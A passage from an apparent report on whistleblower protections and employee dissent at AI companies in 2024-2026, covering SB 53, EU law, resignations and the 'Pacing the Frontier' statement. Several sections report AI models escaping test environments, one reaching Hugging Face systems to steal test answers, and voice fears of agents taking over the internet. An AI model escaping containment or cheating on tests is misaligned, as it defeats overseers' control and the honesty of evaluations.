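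*OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), is the most detailed outside assessment of the revised policy. AIWI, a nonprofit that advises insiders, had sent OpenAI 13 recommendations on the earlier policy. It found that the revision fully or partly addressed eight of them, including deadlines for replying to people who report concerns. It also found no right of appeal, no separate route for complaints about senior managers, and no sign that employees could enforce the promises in court. American technology companies can usually dismiss staff without giving a reason, and an internal policy rarely changes that.

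| Company | Whistleblowing policy public in January 2026? | Anonymous channel | Criticism by leavers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Open to all staff and contractors | Withdrew its ban in May 2024 |
| Anthropic | Yes, for breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy | For breaches of that policy | Promised in 2024 to allow safety concerns |
| Google DeepMind | No | Not described publicly | Told UK staff in November 2026 that it would not enforce its ban |
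| Meta | No | Not described publicly | Used arbitration against a former director |
| xAI | No | Not described publicly | Terms not public |

Meta's case had little to do with AI, but it shows how far a company can go to silence a former employee. After former Facebook public policy director Sarah Wynn-Williams published a critical memoir, Meta used an arbitration clause in her contract to stop her from promoting it. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* describes a public event where she sealed her lips whenever the conversation approached Facebook. Drew reported that when AIWI campaigned in 2025 for AI companies to publish their policies, one company, which AIWI has not named, sent it a cease-and-desist letter.

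Employees can't tell from a published policy whether the internal reporting channel works. *Call on AI Companies*, the text of AIWI's campaign, reports from interviews that many insiders did not know about, understand or trust their company's channel, and that no major AI company published figures on the outcomes of reports made through its channel. AIWI also cites research that more than 90% of corporate retaliation cases involve people who reported internally. Most employees tell a manager first, so that figure is less alarming than it sounds. Companies have an interest in making these channels work, because they might then learn of a problem before the press does.

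No company has fully granted the third request. OpenAI tells staff that they may always report to an outside authority, including Congress, without asking or informing the company. But this permission does not cover the press, and OpenAI lists media leaks as an example of misconduct. An employee might instead talk to one of the outside groups that test AI models, but those groups are not entirely free to speak either. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, October 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what such groups could publish, because the companies feared for their trade secrets.

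The fourth request has had the least success. OpenAI mentions protection for going public only in an appendix for the European Union, where the law requires it.

### Dangers that are not illegal

The signatories' complaint about whistleblower law was accurate for most of the United States. Congress has protected private-sector whistleblowers industry by industry, often after a disaster. The collapse of the energy company Enron led to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, and the financial crisis of 2008 to the Dodd-Frank Act. These laws cover particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as securities fraud. The Supreme Court has also ruled that Dodd-Frank's protection against retaliation does not cover people who report inside their company but not to the SEC.

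One federal law protects warnings about a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, even if nobody has broken a rule, but it applies only to government employees. California's general whistleblower law covers employees in every industry who reasonably believe they are reporting a breach of the law. New York's law covers such reports as well as warnings about dangers to the public.

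In 2026, an OpenAI model undergoing cybersecurity tests broke out of its test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sayidali and colleagues imagine an employee who saw the risk beforehand and told a government agency. If OpenAI then fired her, she would have to show that she had reported something illegal, and it is not obvious which law a badly secured test would have broken. She would have had a much easier case if she had reported it after the break-in, but her warning would have come too late to prevent it.

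### California's SB 53

California was the first state to pass whistleblower protections specifically for AI. Governor Gavin Newsom signed *SB 53* in September 2025, a year after he vetoed the broader SB 1047, and it took effect in January 2026. The law applies to developers who have used more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model, and places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. In January 2026 only OpenAI was publicly known to meet both conditions, according to *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff, lists Google, Anthropic and xAI alongside OpenAI among the companies that Californian and European rules govern.

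SB 53 gives every employee some protection by making more conduct illegal. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must also report serious incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. They may not make materially false statements about these risks. An employee who sees the company ignoring its safety plan can now report a breach of the law, whereas before SB 53 such a plan was only a voluntary commitment.

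A smaller group may report dangers that break no law. These are employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", which could mean a handful of specialists or a large part of the company, depending on how courts read it. The danger must also be catastrophic, which the law defines as a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve the model helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

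The imagined OpenAI employee would probably fail this test. The model did escape control, but she would have needed reasonable cause to expect enormous harm from it. She would do better to argue that the careless testing breached OpenAI's published safety plan, if the plan covered it. LawAI points out that a risk of 49 deaths falls below the threshold, and that the law excludes a cyberattack of any size if a person directs the model to carry it out. Staff must estimate such harms in advance, for systems whose behaviour even their developers cannot predict well. The Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig, who advised the right-to-warn signatories pro bono, would have preferred to protect anyone who reports in good faith. SB 53 applies that easier standard only to the anonymous internal channel it requires large developers to run.

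The law also bars employers from making or enforcing any agreement that stops employees from disclosing a catastrophic risk or a violation of the law to the state attorney general, federal authorities or responsible people in the company, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). That list does not include journalists, who exposed OpenAI's exit papers, so a company could still ask departing employees to promise not to criticise it in the press.

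If an employee who sues over retaliation shows that her report probably contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove that it would have dismissed her anyway. This helps employees because companies nearly always give another reason for the dismissal. In January 2026, for example, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the firing was unrelated to her concerns and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies.

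The state's penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, which is 0.002% of the revenue of the smallest company that counts as a large developer. Damages and legal fees from a lawsuit are a stronger deterrent. The protections also leave out contractors, who often do safety testing. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* reports that early drafts covered contractors, board members and corporate officers, but the legislature removed them in the final amendment. The attorney general may not be able to do much about a danger that breaks no law, though the office decided to hire an AI expert to help it judge reports of such dangers, according to Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*.

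### European law

The European Union's 2019 whistleblowing directive protects more people, including contractors, job applicants, shareholders and former employees as well as current staff. It generally protects them only if they report a breach of EU law, the same basic limit as in California's older law. But the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks to the public, which means reports of many safety failures can qualify. From August 2026, the Act extends the directive's protection to people who report breaches of the Act, according to Longterm Wiki's *AI Whistleblower Protections*. The EU opened a secure online channel for such reports in November 2025.

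European law comes closest to granting the signatories' fourth request. It can protect someone who goes to the press after reporting to the company or an authority and getting no proper response in time. It can also protect people who skip that step because they reasonably believe that the public is in imminent danger, or that going to the authority would expose them to retaliation or allow evidence to be destroyed. These conditions address much of the companies' objection, because a court can decide whether the other routes had failed.

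An engineer in San Francisco could send a report to Brussels, but if her employer then fired her, she would probably have to rely on American law. Google DeepMind's London staff are also outside the EU, but Britain's Public Interest Disclosure Act of 1998 protects disclosures about danger to anyone's health or safety, whether or not the danger is illegal. The Act also voids contract terms that would prevent such disclosures.

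### The federal bill

Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in the US Senate in May 2025, with support from both parties. It would protect private-sector AI workers who report a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, as government employees are already protected. The imagined employee at OpenAI would have a good case under it without having to identify a broken law or predict 50 casualties. The bill would also stop employers from forcing these disputes into private arbitration.

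Supporters can point out that courts have applied the same standard to government employees for decades. But it may suit reports about AI less well than reports about unsafe food. Iskander Haykel of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, told Transformer that it is less clear whether the standard's terms would cover unfamiliar risks, such as highly persuasive AI.

In June 2026 the bill was still in committee, and only one of the committee's 23 members was a cosponsor, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. That month Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly the same text, extended to cover contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. By mid-October the House had passed its version of the defence bill and the Senate's had cleared committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate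 2027 National Defense Authorization*), but the two chambers had not agreed on a final text.

Congress could also weaken California's law. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described a draft Senate bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws, possibly including parts of SB 53. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, reported in September that there was almost no chance of federal action before the November elections.

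### A lawsuit against xAI

No court appears to have ruled yet on SB 53's whistleblower protections. The closest to a test is a lawsuit that Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, filed in a California court in June 2026. Kim joined xAI in 2024 and soon rose to a leadership position. He claims that Elon Musk expected proper safety testing but that Jimmy Ba, a co-founder and Kim's supervisor, rejected his attempts to introduce it for the chatbot Grok. He says Ba fired him in September 2025, just before he was due to brief the company's leaders on safety. xAI did not immediately respond to the allegations, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026).

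xAI fired Kim before SB 53 took effect, so he has to rely on older California law. That law fits his case awkwardly, because arguing that Grok was dangerous is not enough. He therefore alleges that by neglecting safety xAI "virtually guaranteed that the Company would commit unlawful acts", from encouraging discrimination to spreading weapons of mass destruction. If the court accepts this, AI employees in California will be able to use the general whistleblower law for many warnings about future harm, without meeting SB 53's threshold of 50 casualties.

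## Public resignations and appeals to courts and governments, 2025 to 2026

Whistleblower laws mostly protect the person who speaks out, without changing the company's decision. To change it, staff need support from someone with power over the company. In 2025, former OpenAI employees appealed to two state attorneys general who could block the company's plans, and OpenAI gave up an important part of those plans. Researchers who resigned publicly in 2026 reached far more people but achieved less.

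### OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI's nonprofit still controlled its commercial arm after the crisis of November 2023. In December 2024 the company announced a plan to end that control. The commercial arm would become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. The nonprofit would receive shares and pay for charitable work in areas such as health and education. OpenAI argued that it needed far more capital than its founders had expected, and that investors wanted ordinary shares. The Japanese investor SoftBank could also cut its contribution to a 2025 funding round by billions of dollars if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of that year.

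Elon Musk was already suing OpenAI over its turn towards profit. On 11 April 2025, twelve former employees asked the court to accept a brief opposing the change. They included Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders and Rosie Campbell, and their lawyer was Lawrence Lessig, who had advised the right-to-warn signatories. They wrote that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly told staff that the nonprofit's control was essential to the mission, and had used this assurance to recruit people who could have worked elsewhere. Only insiders could testify that managers had relied on it when hiring. OpenAI answered that the nonprofit would remain and its mission would stay the same.

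Later that month about ten former employees joined Geoffrey Hinton, legal scholars and others in an open letter called "Not for Private Gain". They addressed it to the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is headquartered. The signatories asked both officials to stop the restructuring and keep the nonprofit in charge. State attorneys general have a duty to see that charities use their assets for their stated purposes, whereas a former employee who sues over a charity's plans may struggle to show a personal injury.

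On 5 May OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. It said it made the decision after hearing from civic leaders and talking to both attorneys general. The commercial arm would still become a public benefit corporation.

The attorneys general probably did most to bring this about, since OpenAI could not safely restructure over their objections. Both had begun looking into the plan months before the former employees wrote to them, and a coalition of California charities had been urging the state to act. Musk's lawsuit made restructuring riskier still. The former employees strengthened a case that others had started. They were helpful witnesses because they had believed in the original structure and, unlike Musk, most of them had no competing company to promote.

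OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025, after agreeing terms with both states:

- The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- The Foundation's safety committee can stop the release of a model.
- On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission and not shareholders' financial interests.
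- The Foundation owns about 26% of the company, a stake then worth about $130 billion. Microsoft owns about 27%, and employees and other investors hold the rest.

This was a partial concession. Under the old structure, OpenAI capped investors' profits and promised anything above the cap to the nonprofit. The new structure has no cap, so if the company becomes enormously valuable, the public's share could be much smaller than OpenAI first promised. The Foundation's and the company's boards also had almost the same members at the start, which makes it hard to imagine the Foundation confronting the company. But the terms should last longer than Google's pledge on weapons, because OpenAI made its commitments to officials who can take it to court.

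Musk's case went to trial in spring 2026. In May the jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge accepted its finding. The verdict left the restructuring in place without settling whether OpenAI had broken its founding promises. The former employees had achieved much more by appealing to the attorneys general than to the court.

### Two resignations in February 2026

Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards at Anthropic, resigned on 9 February 2026 and planned to study poetry. "The world is in peril," he wrote in a public letter, and Gizmodo noted that he meant a series of connected crises as well as AI and biological weapons. He also wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, and that "we constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most." *Anthropic ‘Head of the Safeguards Research Team’ Resigns* interprets this as a complaint that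 Anthropic put competition ahead of safety. That may be what he meant, but he named no decision that he wanted the company to change.

Later that month Anthropic loosened its main safety policy. The old version committed the company to stop training a model that reached a dangerous level of ability unless it could be sure of adequate safeguards. The new one replaced that commitment with more flexible responses. According to Semafor, an executive said it made little sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Sharma may have hoped to make Anthropic more cautious. The new policy was less cautious, though nothing public connects it with his departure.

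Zoë Hitzig, an economist who had worked at OpenAI for two years, resigned on the same day as Sharma. OpenAI had just begun testing advertisements in ChatGPT. In an essay for The New York Times, she wrote that this concerned her because people had told ChatGPT about their illnesses, relationships and religious doubts, thinking it had no motive to sell them anything. She did not think advertising was wrong in itself. She expected OpenAI's first advertisements to follow its rules, but thought the company would have a strong incentive to weaken those rules once it depended on the revenue. She argued that this had already happened at Facebook.

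Hitzig suggested, as alternatives, that the businesses that gained most from AI could subsidise free access for everyone else, or that an independent body with binding powers could control how OpenAI used people's conversations. OpenAI said that it labelled advertisements clearly, kept them separate from ChatGPT's answers and did not let them influence those answers. It also argued that advertising would pay for free access. It went ahead with the test and later expanded it.

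*AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that week's departures from OpenAI and Anthropic together, as warnings of risk. The effects of Sharma's and Hitzig's departures are easier to judge separately. Hitzig objected to one decision, gave her reasons and proposed alternatives, so OpenAI's refusal can easily be recorded as no change. Sharma's letter contained no specific proposal for Anthropic to accept or refuse.

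### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, more than a thousand employees of competing AI companies published a joint statement about the speed of AI development. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) said that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then improve faster than people could understand or control it. It argued that society might need "the option to buy time", but that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. It therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

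The signatories made a narrow request that did not ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, said that those he had spoken to wanted to be able to arrange a pause later, with a third party to check that everyone complied, but did not want one now, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

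The statement had 1,134 signatures on the first day, according to Stan's *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026). The count rose to 1,273 on 30 July, according to Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (2026), and Willison recorded 1,324 a few days later. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces an estimate that 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed by the first evening, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind. These shares are rough because the staff totals came from LinkedIn.

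The list also included people who run the companies. Dario Amodei signed as Anthropic's chief executive, with several of his co-founders. The chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao, signed too. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement within hours. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. On 4 June, nearly eight weeks before the statement, Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development.

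The signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" wanted a third party to do something that many of their managers also wanted, so the statement was not dissent. The Google employees who opposed Maven, by contrast, wanted their managers to give up a contract. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement, but that does not make it a successful protest, because endorsing it did not require them to give up or commit to anything. Managers could even use the statement to argue for carrying on, because it explained why no company could be expected to slow down alone.

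Still, not everyone on the list was comfortable being named. akrolsmir's copy of the first day's list, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), shows that 267 of the 1,134 signatories, nearly a quarter, were anonymous, though some may simply have wanted privacy. Other signatories went well beyond the agreed text in their personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the race to a runaway nuclear chain reaction, and his colleague Micah Carroll wrote that the world might urgently want an internationally coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban.

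Critics thought the statement was too mild. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, objected to the statement's hopeful opening sentence. He argued that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a large chance of collapsing, nobody would begin by praising the commutes it could offer. Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, replied that the mild wording had allowed so many senior people to sign. Someone could support preparing for a slowdown without thinking it was time for one.

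The statement's main achievement may have been to show employees how many others shared their concern. John Schulman, by then chief scientist of Thinking Machines Lab, said he signed because the statement would help establish this "common knowledge". He also wanted the companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved, which was more than the statement called on them to do.

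### What OpenAI and Anthropic paused

A week before the statement came out, OpenAI disclosed the security breach at Hugging Face. Two of its models, one an unreleased research system, had broken in to steal the answers to the test they were taking. Anthropic soon reported that its own models had reached real computer systems during tests. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that these models were running without their usual cyber safeguards, and that in one case an outside contractor's test environment had allowed internet access by mistake.

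Both companies then stopped some of their work.

| Company | What it stopped | What it continued |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Some evaluations, some model training, and all research use of the unreleased model involved in the breach | Began training a significantly more powerful model on 28 August |
| Anthropic | Some evaluations and some training, with the affected teams moved to other work until they met security criteria | Kept developing more powerful models |

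Fortune (2026) reported that some people in the industry saw the training pauses as a direct result of the employees' statement. The order of events makes this unlikely for OpenAI's first pause. Altman said on a podcast that the breach had forced OpenAI to stop training. Mowshowitz was already referring to Altman's account the day after the statement appeared, which would have left OpenAI only about a day to read the statement, stop training and explain the decision.

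Anthropic's pause became public around 1 September, so the statement could have influenced it. But the conditions Anthropic set for the affected teams concerned security, which suggests that managers were responding to the incidents. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reports that both companies acted partly in response to concern among staff. This is plausible, because managers would find it harder to carry on as before just after a thousand employees had signed a warning. The incidents were still the main cause, and they had also caused much of the concern among staff.

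Several outside experts thought the breach might have reached the "critical" level in OpenAI's safety policy, at which the company had promised to halt development until it had better controls. OpenAI has not confirmed that the breach reached that level.

Neither company completely stopped building more powerful models. The pauses interrupted the companies' own training and testing. By contrast, the export controls the government used earlier in the summer made Anthropic withdraw two finished models from customers for several weeks.

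### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Both companies had announced their pauses by the time Jacob Coxon resigned on 8 September. Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, when it learns from huge amounts of data. He had joined OpenAI in 2023 and moved to Anthropic in 2026 because of its reputation for safety, and was now leaving the industry.

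In seven posts on X, he wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He thought OpenAI's staff had not properly absorbed what was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff understood it well but raced anyway because they trusted no rival to act responsibly. He suggested that a solution might require sacrifices, such as a temporary ban on making models more capable. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that he also called on other employees to rethink their work.

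His criticism was more limited than the headlines suggested. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* notes that he called the companies' safety work inadequate for the pressure they were under, not fake. He told an interviewer that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*. He feared that it would, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. He was thus making a forecast based on inside knowledge, and he disclosed no particular act of wrongdoing.

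The forecast came partly from a conversation with Anthropic's head of research about the company's plans for the next year. *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (不懂经, 2026), citing a New York magazine article, reports that Coxon had expected society to take the problem seriously as superintelligence approached. Instead, he heard colleagues say that regulation would not arrive in time and that international cooperation was even less likely.

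Coxon left Anthropic after only four months, two months before any of his equity there would have vested, and he still held equity in OpenAI. This makes it hard to accuse him of promoting Anthropic's shares, a common reply to employees who say that their company's technology could end the world. Critics could more fairly object that four months is a short time to judge a company, and that he had worked on making models more capable rather than on safety.

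### Why so many people noticed

Coxon's first post had 169 million views by 13 September, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026). That was about 28 times as many as Jan Leike's resignation post in 2024. Sharma's post drew roughly a million views in two days. Coxon was less senior than either of them, so his rank can't explain the difference.

His colleagues' replies probably helped. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, wrote that Coxon was right and that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Their colleague Joe Benton called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport explained that he found these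 replies more shocking than the resignation. Readers can more easily dismiss one former employee as mistaken or bitter than several current employees who have good reasons to keep quiet.

Their agreement is strong evidence of what Anthropic's safety researchers believe, but weaker evidence that they are right. Hubinger's 10% is a personal estimate. Lichtenberg also raises the possibility of an "availability cascade", in which a claim, true or false, comes to seem more plausible because people keep hearing it.

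Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published his call for "extreme caution" and a coordinated slowdown two days before Coxon resigned, according to a Wall Street Journal report republished by To Vima. He had reached a similar view independently, though he also seemed to support Coxon and paddo lists him among those who responded.

Preparation may also have helped Coxon's post spread. The Journal published its exclusive interview with him 18 minutes before his thread appeared, and several accounts focused on AI policy shared the thread within 15 minutes, so the first wave of attention was not entirely spontaneous. People who resign to warn the public commonly brief a reporter first, and doing so doesn't make the warning less sincere.

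### The response from companies and politicians

At first, Anthropic told CBS that it had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry, and OpenAI declined to comment. On 12 September, four days after the resignation, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly. The next day he told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed.

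Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI had begun to speed up its own development during the summer, and the Hugging Face breach had shown what a group of misbehaving AI agents could do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over much of the internet. He then proposed three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators lasting access to its work, much like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
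2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of development, with government help where competition law would otherwise stand in the way.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed only to the first. Amodei added that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", so he rejected the temporary ban Coxon had suggested.

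Coxon may have influenced when the essay appeared, but little suggests that he caused the commitment. Anthropic had been asking for ways to slow AI development since June, and both of Amodei's reasons predate the resignation. The essay is better evidence that the same events had alarmed managers and staff. The commitment was also a real change, since evaluators inside a company can see things that it would not choose to publish.

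凤凰网's *因“末日警告”走红 前研究员批评Anthropic* (2026) reported that Coxon, in a question-and-answer session on 15 September, blamed Anthropic for starting much of the recent race to build AI that improves itself. He said that Anthropic's push had led OpenAI to drop side projects such as Sora, its video generator. Anthropic's leaders thought they should take part in the race because it was inevitable, but Coxon thought that anyone who can't stop such a race should stay out of it. Amodei answers that if Anthropic goes too slowly, the wrong people will end up controlling the technology, which also makes a disaster more likely.

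They disagree mainly about what happens when one careful company drops out. If its rivals carry on at the same speed, the world loses a careful developer and gains nothing. If the rivals were racing partly to keep up with it, they might slow down. Coxon's remark about Sora supports the second possibility, but OpenAI had many other reasons to focus on its main products.

Other critics questioned whether Amodei should have so much say. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepted that commercial competition was making AI more dangerous, but noted that Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares. He doubted that the industry should police itself. Altman and Musk both welcomed Amodei's plan.

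Politicians responded to Coxon within days. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell". In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for a treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP proposed banning the development of models that were out of control. But much of the political activity had begun earlier. The week before, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had introduced a bill to ban superintelligence and pause the development of new models until a regulator had set rules. On 3 September, the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), from the sponsors of three state AI laws, had cited the summer's incidents. A month before that, the Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026) had called for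 mandatory rules, citing both the incidents and the employees' statement.

Politicians could therefore use what employees said to support proposals they already had. This was a smaller role than the former OpenAI employees played in 2025, when they sent their letter to officials who could stop a particular transaction. No American official could simply order the coordinated halt Coxon wanted, and Congress had not passed the Sanders and Casar bill by early December.

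### From resignations to proposed limits

More employees explained their departures that autumn. David Robinson, who left OpenAI in October, wrote that frontier companies should operate like nuclear power stations or busy airports, where one person's mistake does not cause a catastrophe. He and his colleagues had been too busy preparing each release to think about fundamental changes. Jeff Wu, who had signed the 2025 court brief, had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic. He said that OpenAI justified building more powerful models by stressing AI's benefits and playing down the worst risks, while Anthropic justified it by stressing the risks and telling itself that its competitors were worse.

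In November, Amodei (2026) reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that outside evaluators had started work inside Anthropic. He also outlined a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators at every frontier company, and set speed limits on AI that builds its own successors. He still thought pausing AI development was neither feasible nor desirable. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) supported much of the proposed law but was less impressed by Anthropic's strategy of leading the industry so that others will copy its safety practices. He argued that a company that stays in front also makes its competitors go faster, and that Anthropic's practices were not good enough to justify that.

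OpenAI made its own proposal on 30 November, in which Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing they have adequate safeguards. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. To decide when a model has reached a limit, they proposed using perplexity, a measure favoured by Pachocki, which records how well a model predicts text.

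Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. He published Anthropic's own results on the measure and offered to work with OpenAI, but he thought perplexity missed much of what makes a model capable and was easy to manipulate. Companies also improve models through reinforcement learning, which rewards the models for completing tasks. A limit on perplexity would encourage companies to do more of this, so a model could become much more capable while staying within the limit.

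Pachocki and Kaplan both signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July, and four months later their companies were discussing how to measure the pace of AI development. Senior scientists with a say in company policy had advanced the idea to that stage after the summer's incidents. As of 5 December, the companies had not agreed on a measure or a limit.

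## How often staff dissent has changed a decision

Researchers have counted hundreds of protests by technology workers but haven't produced a success rate for protests about AI. The main counts either omit outcomes or include very few disputes between AI companies and their own staff. As a rough guide, in a tally of 18 well-documented disputes since 2018, companies changed at least part of the disputed decision in ten, and staff were probably the main cause in five of those.

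### Counts of worker protest

*$100,000 or the Robot Gets it! Tech Workers' Resistance Guide* (Abdalla, 2025) counted protests at Google and Microsoft using an archive of national and regional US newspapers from the 1980s to March 2025. The search returned 11,859 articles. Two people selected 1,201 by title, read those in full and found 154 that described something workers had done to advance a political or social goal. From these they extracted 153 actions, including petitions, leaks, lawsuits and resignations.

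Most of the actions had nothing to do with AI. The largest group, 43, concerned pay, benefits and employment status, and many others concerned harassment or discrimination. Only seven were classed as AI ethics. Another seven were about military work and 15 about Palestine. Some of these also involved AI, including the protests against Maven and Nimbus.

Abdalla writes that successes have become "increasingly infrequent", but this is a judgement from well-known cases, because Abdalla did not record how the 153 actions turned out. Reported actions at both companies peaked in the late 2010s. The later decline could mean that fewer people protested or that newspapers lost interest, and Abdalla acknowledges that the data can't distinguish between the two.

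The study did measure which actions protesters believe work. Current and recent employees of the two companies who had taken part in protests looked at four kinds of action at a time and chose the most and the least effective. An action's score is the share of times they chose it as most effective minus the share of times they chose it as least effective, so scores range from −1 to 1. Forming a union scored 0.75, striking 0.63, leaking openly 0.55 and resigning in public protest 0.30. Petitions and similar internal protests scored −0.20, although they were among the actions newspapers reported most often. Quitting quietly scored −0.75. When the employees were asked about immediate impact, forming a union scored only 0.03.

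These scores come from a very small group, since only five people ranked all 37 kinds of action. The paper also argues for more radical tactics, and people who have risked their jobs in a protest may overrate how much such risks achieve. The scores are mainly useful as predictions to compare with actual outcomes.

The longest list of protests is the *Collective Action in Tech* archive, which Tan and Nedzhvetskaya (2020) began compiling from news reports. It had 506 entries by March 2023. The archive includes only actions by at least two employees over a cause that matters to people outside the company, so it leaves out lone resignations. Many entries for 2021 and 2022 concern pay, safety or union votes, often at Amazon's warehouses and Apple's shops. The volunteers who run the archive say on its website that they want to build "a counter-power" to the technology industry, which gives them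 a reason to look hard for protests and perhaps to prefer inspiring ones.

In *The Role of Workers in AI Ethics and Governance*, Nedzhvetskaya and Tan (2021) found that only 25 of the more than 300 actions in the archive from 2010 to 2020 were related to AI, and ten of those were against specific contracts. Even these 25 include actions by food couriers in China, Uber drivers and people doing piecework on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, who were mostly objecting to how companies treated them. The list gives signature counts for most of the letters but seldom records what the company did next.

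Boag and colleagues took their 150 ethics-related actions from the same archive. They classified the actions by type, using the political scientist Gene Sharp's scheme for nonviolent resistance. They did not code outcomes because, they explain, the archive records single actions, while success usually comes from a campaign, which may take years and later lose some of what it won. They say, again from particular cases and not a count, that protests by 1% to 3% of a company's workers sometimes won in 2017 and 2018, and that companies have since become more willing to wait out the bad press.

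Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026) recorded outcomes in *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*. They searched a public database of AI incidents for words such as "protest", "petition" and "sue", then added cases from two earlier studies and the press. They kept those of the 87 candidates in which identifiable people made a specific demand of an identifiable organisation, and stopped adding cases when new ones revealed no new patterns, which left 43. One researcher coded all the cases, two others each checked half, and the three settled disagreements over 12 cases by looking for more evidence.

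By the researchers' coding, organisations abandoned the disputed system or feature in 16 of the 43 cases. In another 14 they repaired it, paid compensation or changed a policy. Six cases ended in symbolic change or none, and seven were unresolved. There was some real change in 30 of the 43 cases (70%), but this isn't a success rate for challenges to AI in general, because the researchers chose cases for variety and good documentation. One of the two earlier studies was also about why institutions abandon algorithms, and half of the 16 abandonment cases cite it as a source.

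Only two of the 43 cases, Maven and Nimbus, are protests by an AI company's own staff. The rest mostly involve lawsuits, regulators, campaign groups or people harmed by an AI system. Some involve workers, such as Houston teachers and Hollywood writers, but those workers were challenging AI that someone else wanted to use on them or in place of them. Pi and colleagues record Nimbus as unresolved and Maven as an abandoned system, although Google abandoned only its own part of Maven and the Pentagon kept the system.

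### Eighteen disputes since 2018

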